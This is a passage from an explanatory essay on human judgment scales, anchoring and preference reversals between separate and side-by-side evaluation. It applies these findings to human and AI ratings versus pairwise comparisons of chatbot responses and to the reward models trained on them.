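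But a modulus fixes each rater's scale at only one point. If the same raters have exponents of 1, 2 and 0.5 and agree on a score of 10 for item 1, they now give item 4 scores of 80, 640 and about 28, and the item share is only 31 percent. The disagreement grows with distance from the modulus. This is one reason to put the reference item near the middle of the range. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, describe this placement as normal practice when linguists ask people how acceptable sentences sound. Another reason they give is that if the reference sentence is an excellent one with a score of 100, nearly all the other ratings have to fit between 0 and 100.

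Several reference items can determine the exponent as well as the modulus. Kahneman and colleagues propose a small set of hypothetical benchmark cases for valuing environmental damage. The cases would range widely in severity, the public would largely agree on how serious each was, and experts and politicians would have some hope of agreeing on what each was worth. People would compare a new case with the benchmarks, and its place among them would set its dollar value. Sunstein and colleagues similarly suggest that juries rank the case before them among exemplar cases instead of naming a sum.

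With this method, people only have to rank cases. Society also has to argue about the dollar values only once, over imaginary cases, instead of in the middle of a lawsuit. But the resulting values are coarse. If one benchmark is worth $1 million and the next $10 million, a case between them could be worth nearly anything in that range. More benchmarks would narrow the range, but only until neighbouring ones became so similar that people disagreed about where a new case belonged.

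The remaining remedies adjust the numbers after people have given them. The table shows the item share for the three original raters, with no supplied modulus, and then for the same raters with exponents of 1, 2 and 0.5.

| Treatment of the ratings | Item share, same exponent | Item share, different exponents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 12% |
| Logarithms | 7% | 10% |
| Logarithms, minus each rater's average | 100% | 78% |
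| The same, divided by each rater's standard deviation | 100% | 100% |
| Ranks | 100% | 100% |

*Standardization* subtracts a rater's average from each of their ratings and divides the result by that rater's standard deviation, giving z-scores. Schütze and Sprouse recommend it for bounded ratings too, where some people use only the top or only the middle of the scale. Raw logarithms have an additional problem with dollar amounts because many people answer $0, and zero has no logarithm.

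Each of these corrections loses information. A rater who gives low numbers may have stricter standards and not just a smaller unit, but subtracting the rater's average removes the difference in both cases. If a rater really sees little difference between the items, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the small differences in their ratings and any noise in them. Converting ratings to ranks discards how far apart the rater placed the items.

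Standardization and ranks also assume that the raters saw comparable items. Suppose one rater judges only items 1 and 2, and another only items 3 and 4. After subtracting each rater's average, items 1 and 3 have the same score, although item 3 is four times as strong. They also get the same rank. Having all raters judge a few of the same items would solve this, because the shared items serve as a modulus.

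No treatment removes the error term. Ranking the Texans' awards removed every difference in modulus and exponent, but about half of the variation in how people ordered the cases remained. Averaging over more people reduces this remaining variation if it is noise, but only hides it if it is disagreement.

### Agreement on an arbitrary number

An *anchor* is a number that someone considers as a possible answer, and it pulls their answer towards itself even if it has nothing to do with the question. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number, said whether the number of doctors in the local phone directory was higher or lower than that, and then estimated the number of doctors. Their estimates correlated strongly with those digits.

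Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman measured how strongly anchors affect estimates by giving one group a high anchor and another a low one. They divided the difference between the groups' median answers by the difference between the anchors. A result of 0 means the anchors had no influence, and 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. Across 20 estimation problems, the median result was 0.49.

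Anchors also shift willingness to pay. Visitors to the San Francisco museum said how much they would give to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Those who first considered $5 offered $20.30 on average, and those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Across the study's five questions, 4.3 percent of people who answered without an anchor gave a number above the highest anchor, but 21.6 percent of those asked to consider that anchor said it was too low.

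A modulus can be just as arbitrary, even though it is assigned to a particular item and raters are supposed to work out ratios from it. If one group of raters is told that item 1 is worth $10 and another is told that it is worth $10,000, and both follow the instruction faithfully, the raters within each group will agree perfectly. The item share within each group will be 100 percent, but the two groups' answers will differ by a factor of a thousand.

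Giving everyone the same starting number does no harm in loudness experiments, because the experimenter wants only the ratios. In a courtroom, the absolute amount matters because someone has to pay it. Giving jurors a starting number moves the arbitrary choice from the twelve of them to whoever picked the number. Agreement among people who all had the same starting number therefore doesn't show that the amount means anything. Testing that requires checking whether a different, equally reasonable starting number would have produced the same amount.

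People who name larger sums may really care more, in which case private moduli are not arbitrary. Kahneman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. People's stated payments usually correlated weakly or not at all with their income or their involvement in environmental issues. In the jury study, the average size of a person's awards was not significantly related to demographic traits, or to how much weight the person said they gave to malice or to the plaintiff's injuries. The researchers concede that they can't say how much of the variation is arbitrary. Weak correlations with a few traits also don't rule out a real difference that nobody measured.

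A theory of what punitive damages are for can make their size meaningful. One economic theory holds that they exist because some wrongdoers are never caught. Under this theory, a company that causes $200,000 of harm and has a one in four chance of being held liable should pay $800,000 when it is, including $600,000 in punitive damages. Two jurors who accept the theory and the odds will calculate the same figure. Sunstein thinks that such theories might reduce the noise but notes that many people involved in law and policy do not accept them. In Read the Sequences' *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that many forecasts of human-level AI lack any such basis and only express a feeling about the problem's difficulty as a number of years.

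### Do people judge ratios at all?

So far we have assumed that a person who writes 20 after writing 10 means "twice as much". Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, describes two ways to test this assumption, both from his 1996 theory. Both tests use a version of the task in which listeners adjust a tone until it sounds, say, three times as loud as another.

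- *Commutativity*: doubling the loudness and then tripling the result should lead to the same tone as tripling first and then doubling.
- *Multiplicativity*: either route should lead to the same tone as making the original six times as loud in one step.

If commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions, a ratio scale of loudness exists. Each instruction then corresponds to a fixed multiplier, although the multiplier for "three times" might be 3.5. If multiplicativity also holds, researchers can take the number words literally.

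Psychologists at the University of Regensburg ran the tests on ten listeners, most of them at two starting levels. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. One typical listener, starting from a tone of 40 decibels, reached 86.5 decibels by doubling the loudness and then tripling it, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling. The same listener chose a tone of only 81.9 decibels as "six times as loud". On average, the two steps produced a higher level than even the tone listeners chose as seven times as loud.

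The discrepancy might have come from errors building up over two adjustments. To check, the experimenters had two of the listeners match the original tone and then make the result six times as loud, which also takes two adjustments. The discrepancy remained. Narens reports the same pattern for brightness, and for loudness when listeners had to produce a half, a third and a sixth.

A person who only stretched or squeezed ratios by an exponent *b* would pass the multiplicativity test, because 2ᵇ × 3ᵇ = 6ᵇ. So the rater model cannot account for failures of the test by adjusting each rater's *b*, and its straight line between log strength and log rating is only an approximation. Narens concludes that researchers should not assign a number to a stimulus just because that number appeared in the instructions. He still thinks that methods that don't take the number words literally can recover ratio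 scales from such data.

The psychologist Warren Torgerson raised a more radical doubt in 1961, conjecturing that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, whether an experimenter calls it a ratio or a difference. Part of the evidence came from an experiment by Wendell Garner, who asked people to set the loudness of a tone between two others, first to make the differences in loudness equal and then to make the ratios equal. If the outer tones had loudnesses of 2 and 8, the middle tone would need a loudness of 5 for equal differences and 4 for equal ratios. But thirteen of the eighteen participants chose the same tone both times.

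In a more direct test, Narens and two colleagues asked six people to triple a tone's loudness and to add a fixed difference in loudness, in both orders. With ordinary numbers, the order matters. Tripling 10 and then adding 5 gives 35, but adding 5 first and then tripling gives 45. Four of the six people ended up at the same loudness either way, as they would if they treated "add this difference" as another multiplication.

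Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, defends the view that people subtract whether they are asked to judge ratios or differences. If so, someone who calls one item "four times" as strong as another has judged the difference between them and expressed it as a ratio. The logarithm of the answer would then be a better guide to the perceived gap than the answer itself, and Stevens's curved plots would no longer show that the category steps were unequal. However, five of Garner's participants and two of Narens's did treat ratios and differences differently.

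The psychologist Donald Laming questions whether people have an internal scale to report from. *The Measurement of Sensation* (Laming, 1997) offers an alternative to Stevens's account, and *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) returns to the argument that people judge things only in relation to other things. If he is right, a rater's private modulus could shift with whatever the rater saw last, so subtracting each rater's average would remove only part of the variation.

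Tones are the easiest material for Stevens's method, and the results for sentences are worse. Jon Sprouse adapted the techniques of Narens and the psychologist Duncan Luce to judgments of how acceptable sentences sound. Schütze and Sprouse report that people could not make ratio comparisons between two sentences, possibly because acceptability has no meaningful zero, without which "twice as acceptable" has no clear meaning. Although the scale was open, participants also kept returning to a few round numbers, such as multiples of ten. In a comparison of several German sentence types, magnitude estimation was no more sensitive than an ordinary bounded scale, and its answers varied more.

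Rating a chatbot's answer is more like rating a sentence than a tone, because it is hard to say what an answer of zero quality would be, particularly since a false answer can be worse than none. An annotator who gives one answer 100 and another 50 may mean only that the first is much better.

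## When judging alone and judging side by side give different orders

Jurors and listeners disagreed much more about sizes than about order, but the order isn't fully reliable either, because it can change with how people are asked. In *separate evaluation* a person judges an item by itself, and in *joint evaluation* the person judges it beside others. Psychologists call it a *preference reversal* when two ways of asking about the same items produce opposite orders.

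### A fraud and an injured child

Kahneman and colleagues paired the case of the faulty child-safety cap from the jury experiment with a case of business fraud. They asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages in one case or both.

| Median award | Fraud | Child's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Each case judged alone | $5 million | $2 million |
| Both cases judged together | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

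Seventy-five percent of the people who judged both cases gave the larger award for the injury. Real juries would never discover the conflict, because each hears only one case.

The cases also differed in compensation, with $10 million for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury. Those figures could have served as anchors, and Sunstein and colleagues argue that anchors have more influence on a judgment made in isolation. A larger experiment in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) therefore set compensation at $500,000 in every case. It tested three pairs of cases, each with one physical injury and one financial loss, as part of a study of 1,035 Texans. Participants judged one case alone. They then read the other, said whether it deserved more or less punishment than the first, and judged it on the same scale.

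Averaged over the three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Punishment ratings on a scale from 0 to 8 shifted in the same way.

Comparison therefore changes awards even when the anchors are equal. But unequal anchors probably contributed to the original reversal. There, the injury award rose only from $2 million to $2.5 million, while the fraud award fell by 90 percent. When compensation was equal, the financial awards barely moved.

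### Coral reefs and bone-marrow cancer

Kahneman and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgments of public causes. They used two problems: damage to Asian coral reefs from cyanide fishing, and a rise in multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) among the elderly. Each participant judged one problem and then the other, and was told to consider both before answering the second time, so the first answer was a separate evaluation and the second a joint one.

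| Question | Reefs, judged first | Myeloma, judged first | Reefs, judged second | Myeloma, judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, 0 to 6 (museum visitors) | 3.78 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction from contributing, 0 to 6 (museum visitors) | 3.54 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction from contributing, 0 to 6 (Austin residents) | 3.47 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Willingness to pay (Austin residents) | $45 | $69 | $59 | $109 |

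The order reversed in all three sets of ratings but not in the payments. People offered more for myeloma even when they saw it first, and comparison widened the gap from $24 to $50.

Kahneman and colleagues nevertheless consider the dollar result especially informative. "Important" can mean "important for an environmental problem", so a change in importance ratings might only reflect a change in what the word means. A dollar is worth the same whichever cause it goes to, so they conclude that comparing the causes changed how much people valued them. Their conclusion assumes that people use dollars as a fixed unit, and the evidence on private moduli gives some reason to doubt that they do.

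Another test used seven pairs of problems, each with one ecological issue and one public-health issue. One group considered 12 to 14 problems independently and said how much they would pay towards each. Another group chose which of two programmes to keep if the budget could not cover both. Among people who offered different amounts for the two problems in a pair, an average of 41 percent offered more for the public-health issue. In the group that had to choose, 66 percent of responses favoured the public-health issue. The difference was statistically significant in every pair.

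This test changed both how people saw the problems and how they answered. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish the evaluation *mode*, meaning alone or side by side, from the evaluation *scale*, such as a price, a rating or a choice. In the fraud experiment everyone answered in dollars, so only the mode changed. In the seven pairs, one group gave prices and the other made choices, so the scale changed as well as the mode. The group that gave prices also saw both kinds of problem in one questionnaire, so its judgments were not made completely alone.

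Kahneman and colleagues partly addressed this with five control pairs in which both problems came from the same category. The percentage favouring each problem in these pairs was about the same whether people gave prices or chose, so switching from prices to choices doesn't reorder everything. Choosing may still make people give extra weight to the most important difference between two options. The control pairs would not reveal this, since none of them contained a difference as large as that between human health and ecology.

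### Comparing each item with its own kind

Most people agree that an eagle is large and that a cabin is small, although a cabin is far bigger. They compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Sunstein and colleagues call this *normalization* and argue that it affects emotions and punishments as well as words. A dinner guest who insults the hostess may provoke more anger than an official whose misconduct does far more harm.

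The researchers expected people to see myeloma as a fairly minor public-health problem and reef damage as a serious ecological one. A person who sees only one of them compares it with other problems of the same kind. A general belief that human health matters more than ecology has no effect on that comparison, because it applies equally to everything being compared. When the two problems appear side by side, the difference between the categories becomes obvious. For the same reason, people award more for an injury after seeing a financial case, which reminds them that there are less serious kinds of harm.

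Sunstein and colleagues found what looks like the same pattern in American federal fines. At the time, a serious violation of workplace safety rules carried a maximum fine of $7,000, while illegally importing a wild bird could cost $25,000. Within each agency's list, worse offences generally brought larger fines. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese objected that the gap between agencies might make sense after accounting for state penalties and enforcement rates. In reply, Sunstein and colleagues accepted that a gap alone does not prove incoherence, but doubted that anyone had set the fines with those factors in mind.

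### Attributes that mean little on their own

Reversals also occur between items of the same kind, so categories cannot fully explain them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary tended to offer more, although that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

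Hsee explains this by *evaluability*, which is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. So when students judge one dictionary alone, the cover influences them most. When they see both, they can tell that one has twice as many entries, so the number of entries starts to matter.

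If this is right, making the difficult attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD changers, which hold several discs. One held fewer discs but had less harmonic distortion, which means better sound. Some participants learned only that lower distortion was better. Others also learned that distortion in most models ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent.

| Information about distortion | How people judged | Average offer for 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | Average offer for 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
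|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

When the range was supplied, ratings from people who saw only one machine put the two in the same order as ratings from people who saw both. Adding one sentence about distortion removed the reversal, which is better evidence for the mechanism than another reversal would be.

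Hsee and colleagues explain the reef and myeloma results the same way. It is hard to say how important myeloma is in absolute terms but easier to say how important it is compared with other diseases. The category gives people reference points, as the range did for distortion.

### Why isolated ratings drift towards the middle

Evaluability could also explain why ratings drifted towards the midpoint when people in Sunstein and colleagues' study rated a case on its own. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an invented exam. Each student saw one score and received one of three amounts of information about the exam.

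| What the student knew | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Higher is better, and the average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Higher is better, and scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who could not tell whether a score was good gave ratings near the middle of the scale. They rated the best score only 0.71 points above the worst, while students who knew the range of scores rated it 5.26 points above. Those who knew only the average score mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it.

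The average ratings rise with the exam score in every row, so the drift alone does not reverse the order. But it leaves gaps so small that a little noise in individual ratings can easily reverse it. The order can also reverse when raters know different amounts about the range of scores. Students who know nothing about the range give an applicant with 1,100 a rating of 5.13, while students who know it give a better applicant, with 1,200, only 3.98. Annotators with different levels of expertise could make the same mistake even if they agreed on what makes a response good.

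The drift mattered little among jurors compared with the dollar scale, but it could be a larger part of the problem in a project that uses only bounded ratings.

### Is the side-by-side order better?

Kahneman, Sunstein and their colleagues tend to favour joint evaluation when the two modes conflict. Their case can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. If two orders conflict, a person who has to act on one of them needs a reason to choose it.
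2. Joint evaluation keeps the considerations available in separate evaluation and adds others, such as the difference between harming a child and taking someone's money.
3. The added considerations are relevant by the person's own standards.
4. People who see their separate judgments together would often reject the resulting pattern.

Therefore, when the orders conflict, the joint one is the better guide.

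The second and third premises look strongest when one option contains everything in the other. In another of Hsee's experiments, one set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one of the sets offered more if it was the smaller one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger. The separate judgments are hard to defend because a buyer can throw away the broken pieces.

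In other cases, it is less clear which order is right. Max Bazerman and colleagues asked people to evaluate settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. In joint evaluation, 75 percent preferred receiving $600 while the neighbour got $800 to an equal split of $500 each. In separate evaluation, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable. People who see both options can tell that the equal split gives them $100 less, which is relevant. But disliking unequal treatment is not obviously a mistake, even when it means giving up $100.

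In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, the legal scholar Mark Kelman denies that context-dependent judgment is a cognitive error. He observes that a child's cheating at school could seem trivial after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but he considers this reaction closer to temporary madness than to better reasoning. Someone who answers every misfortune with "It's not cancer" has a wide perspective but may respond badly to ordinary life. On this view, a judgment that changes under comparison was not necessarily irrational.

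Sunstein and colleagues replied that they had not called such judgments irrational and did not think the wider view was always better. They claim only that incoherence is worth reducing, and that other goals can matter more. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, question even this modest claim, because they find little evidence that incoherence does harm. That is less reassuring in court, where the harm from a juror's inconsistent judgment falls on someone else.

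Another objection concerns the third premise. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either mode is reliable. Sunstein points out that joint evaluation can give too much weight to characteristics that have little effect on people's experience. A shopper comparing two CD changers can see that 0.003 percent distortion is lower than 0.01 percent, but may never hear the difference at home with only one machine. Chatbot users also usually read only one answer, so an annotator who sees two may choose based on a difference that neither answer's reader would notice.

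The fourth premise is partly circular, because anyone who looks at both judgments and rejects the pattern is already using joint evaluation. Joint evaluation can also be narrow. It may add only one item, and whoever picks that item can influence the result. Sunstein and colleagues reject simply showing jurors other cases because a well-chosen comparison could push an award up or down. They also report that people agree less when they compare different kinds of harm, such as a person's loss of four fingers and the death of 10,000 migratory birds.

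Joint evaluation is therefore more trustworthy when it reveals something that will matter afterwards, like the extra plates, than when it reveals a difference that matters only while both options are in view.

### When the order should survive

Kahneman and colleagues expect ratings and choices to agree when people spontaneously compare both items with the same set of things. Their control pairs meet this condition, as do severe burns and a sprained ankle. People compare both with other injuries, so they would put them in the same order whether they judged them alone or together.

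The dictionaries and CD changers show that the order can change even within a category if the judge doesn't know the category well enough to recognise good and bad values. Most people have a fair idea of how bad injuries can be, but they need help judging harmonic distortion. The order is therefore most likely to stay the same when the items bring to mind the same comparison set and the judge can tell where their important attributes fall within it.

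Two responses to the same prompt will usually call up the same comparison set, but the annotator may lack the knowledge to judge either one alone. "Because sunlight scatters in the air" can look like a complete answer to why the sky is blue until the annotator sees a response that explains why blue light scatters more than red. An annotator who knows the physics would notice the omission without the second response. (Reversals do occur in judgments of AI outputs, as the next section describes.)

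Annotators are less likely to use the same comparison set when they rate responses to different prompts. An annotator may judge a limerick against other limericks and a piece of tax advice against other tax advice. If the limerick gets a 5 and the tax advice a 3, it doesn't follow that the annotator would choose the limerick over the tax advice.

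## Ratings and rankings of the same model outputs

Ratings of AI outputs usually use a bounded scale, so annotators cannot differ by a factor of a thousand, as people naming dollar amounts can, but smaller differences still cause trouble. Suppose a severe annotator scores the three answers about the sky 4, 2 and 1 out of 5, and a lenient one scores them 5, 5 and 3. They don't contradict each other about the order of any pair. But if the severe annotator had rated only A and the lenient one only B, the thin answer (B) would have beaten the good one (A) by 5 to 4. The lenient annotator may also think A is better than B but be unable to show it, because the scale stops at 5.

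### Sliders, ceilings and standardized scores

A scale with more points should leave more room for such differences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a 100-point scale in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that they would not anchor on their earlier scores.

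The scores still piled up at 1, 50 and 100. The slider started at 50, so some of the 50s came from people who never moved it. The scores at 100 show that a finer scale has a ceiling too. Between these three points the distribution is smooth, perhaps because people couldn't see the numbers and so couldn't favour round ones.

Scale use also changed within a conversation. Most people's opening scores centred near the middle of the scale or slightly above it and covered more than half of its range. In later turns, both answers came from the model that the participant had liked best, and the scores were higher and closer together. A narrow range can therefore mean that a person avoids extreme scores or that the answers were alike.

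Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because they let people express how strongly they prefer an answer and can be turned into rankings later. They concede that a slider is more demanding to use, which adds noise, and that its scores are less comparable between people than ordinal preferences are. One of their remedies is to standardize each participant's scores.

In PRISM, however, everyone wrote their own prompts. A participant who asks about abortion and gets several refusals will have a low average, since refusals lowered scores. Subtracting that average treats the participant as a harsh rater, when the answers may have been bad. The researchers avoided this problem by ranking the models on how often each one beat another, with a tie threshold of 5 points. This makes the result less sensitive to how each person uses the scale, but it loses most of the information about strength of preference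 that the slider was meant to collect.

Adjusting the numbers doesn't help if annotators are judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Written criteria are the obvious remedy, but the format still matters, because people and AI judges have given conflicting verdicts in different formats while following the same criteria.

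### The same person, asked twice

Annotators disagree with each other partly because individual annotators don't score consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person greeted a model with "Hello", got the same friendly reply on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They attributed 57 percent to *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting. They classed another 32 percent as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever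 considerations come to mind. The neutral answer about West, for example, can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater thinks of first. Most of the rest looked like careless mistakes.

These labels depend on how the researchers interpreted the content, and PRISM's design suggests another possible cause. Participants usually saw an answer beside others, so the same person could give a plain greeting a 10 next to three warmer ones and a 100 next to three broken ones without changing their opinion of it.

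A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. When the same annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

Such errors may not cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale's upper limit of 100 could produce the same pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

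Two formats can therefore give different orders even if the change of format has no effect. To show that the format matters, a study has to find more disagreement between formats than it would get by asking the same question again in the same format.

### What happened when ratings met comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early and influential test. They took 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, write five responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then judged the responses in two formats. It rated single responses from 1 to 7, and it chose between pairs of responses to the same instruction. (The paper calls the second format "rankings", but these are pairwise comparisons.)

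The researchers also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen people gave ratings and 13 others made comparisons, with four people judging each item. Everyone received the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined the judgments of three people per item and converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tie.

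| Outcome for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59 percent of pairs when people judged them and 58 percent when GPT-3.5 did. In three quarters of the human disagreements, and an even larger share of GPT-3.5's, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The disagreement rate of about 60 percent that Bansal and colleagues report therefore doesn't mean that the two formats usually gave opposite winners.

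Ratings produced many ties because many responses got the same few numbers. GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6, and 57.4 percent of its pairs became ties after conversion. The human ratings tied in 40.8 percent of pairs. People gave a large share of responses a 7, the top score, and the ratings can't show which of two such responses is better.

A tie also meant something different in each format. In the ratings, two responses tied when their separately chosen scores matched. People making comparisons could choose "Equally Good/Bad" but were advised to use it sparingly. GPT-3.5 had no such option. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. This happened in 47.1 percent of pairs, and these ties measure GPT-3.5's unreliability more than the similarity of the responses.

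Ratings and rankings still disagree when ties are left out. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34 percent of cases for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Random error could account for much of this. To check the comparisons, the researchers measured how often a fourth person agreed with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Under the same scoring rule, the table gives 63.1 percent agreement between human ratings and human comparisons. Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed about as much as a fourth annotator disagreed with the majority when all four made comparisons.

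This doesn't rule out an effect of format. A single person is noisier than a panel, and the 63.1 percent comes from comparing two panels of three. Two panels using the same format might have agreed more than that, but the study didn't test this. The researchers did recalculate their results with different sets of three people, and the rate of disagreement barely changed. But any two sets of three drawn from the same four people share at least two members, so the recalculation doesn't show how much separate panels would differ.

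Agreement was also low in absolute terms. Ratings and rankings gave the same verdict on 40.6 percent of the pairs judged by humans, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance given how often each verdict occurred. All five responses came from the same model, so the responses in many pairs probably differed little. When ratings and rankings picked opposite winners, the two responses' ratings were 1.28 points apart on average, compared with 1.58 when they picked the same winner. This fits random error, which most easily reverses close pairs, but a small change in what annotators care about would reverse the same pairs.

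Some annotators' explanations suggest that such a change occurred. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and the word "peeling", with strict rules about length and wording. Two of the three people who compared two responses to it preferred the second. One said it turned the task into a riddle, while the first was boring. The people who rated each response on its own checked it against the rules, and their typical score was 4 for the first response and 2 for the second.

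The example is only suggestive, because the raters and the comparers were different people and the researchers picked it to illustrate inconsistency. It also fits badly with the example in the paper's abstract, where annotators rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. Here the raters scored the denser response lower and the comparers chose it. The explanations therefore support the idea that people attend to different qualities when rating and comparing, but they don't show that either format consistently favours a particular quality.

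To separate the effect of seeing responses together from the effect of changing the scale, the same team ran a smaller test in which annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side, still from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 pairs, nearly the same rate as before. This may only reflect noise in the ratings, since nobody repeated the separate ratings with new people to check. If the noise is small, the result means that seeing the responses together matters more than switching from numbers to choices.

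### Each format favours its own model

The second experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* gives better evidence of a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. The researchers measured how often the chosen responses beat those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, counting a tie as half a win.

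When people compared the responses, the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1 percent of the time, against 39.2 percent for the one trained on ratings and 33.9 percent for Alpaca without any selection. When people rated the responses instead, the model trained on comparisons no longer led. It improved on Alpaca by 4.3 points, while the model trained on ratings improved on it by 5.

This is less than a full reversal. Ratings produce more ties, and each tie pulls the win rate towards 50 percent. Ties can't put the other model ahead, but a 0.7-point difference on 553 instructions is too small to show that the other model really was ahead.

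The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different type of reward model, based on RoBERTa-Large, and added a control. The original reward models had differed in their training objective as well as their data. One had learned to reproduce the scores, and the other to score the preferred response higher. For the control, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, dropped the ties and trained a reward model on the rest to score the preferred response higher.

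| Data used to train the reward model | Training method | Win rate, evaluated by comparison | Win rate, evaluated by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Predict the winner | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | Predict the score | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to comparisons | Predict the winner | 45.0% | 46.0% |

The control still did worse than the model trained on comparisons when GPT-3.5 compared responses, and better when GPT-3.5 rated them. The advantages of matching the format total 9.1 points in the original experiment (3.4 under comparison and 5.7 under rating) and 6.3 points in the control. On these figures, the training method explains roughly a third of the effect and the labels the rest.

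Losing data to ties can't explain the result either. Conversion removed 57.4 percent of the rated pairs, but the other model was also trained without the 47.1 percent of comparisons that counted as ties. A shortage of data or random error in the labels should make a reward model worse under both kinds of evaluation. But in the table, each kind of feedback produces the better model when the evaluation uses that same kind of feedback.

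On 553 instructions, a win rate can easily be off by two points by chance, so the 2.3-point difference in the control's first column means little by itself. The pattern is more convincing because it recurs across separate sets of instructions, and it also appeared weakly when the researchers trained Alpaca on the selected responses instead of choosing among 64 each time. However, GPT-3.5 both supplied the labels and judged the results. If it had a bias that appeared only in comparisons, such as favouring a certain style, the reward model could have learned that bias and GPT-3.5 would have rewarded it. The table shows that the two formats carried different information, but not that the difference reflects anything people value.

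### AI judges since 2023

GPT-3.5 and Alpaca are now outdated, and the problem shrinks with some better judges. When Bansal and colleagues tried GPT-4, ratings and rankings disagreed on 50 percent of pairs instead of 58 percent. Later studies of AI judges also help to separate the causes, because researchers can ask the same judge the same question as often as they like.

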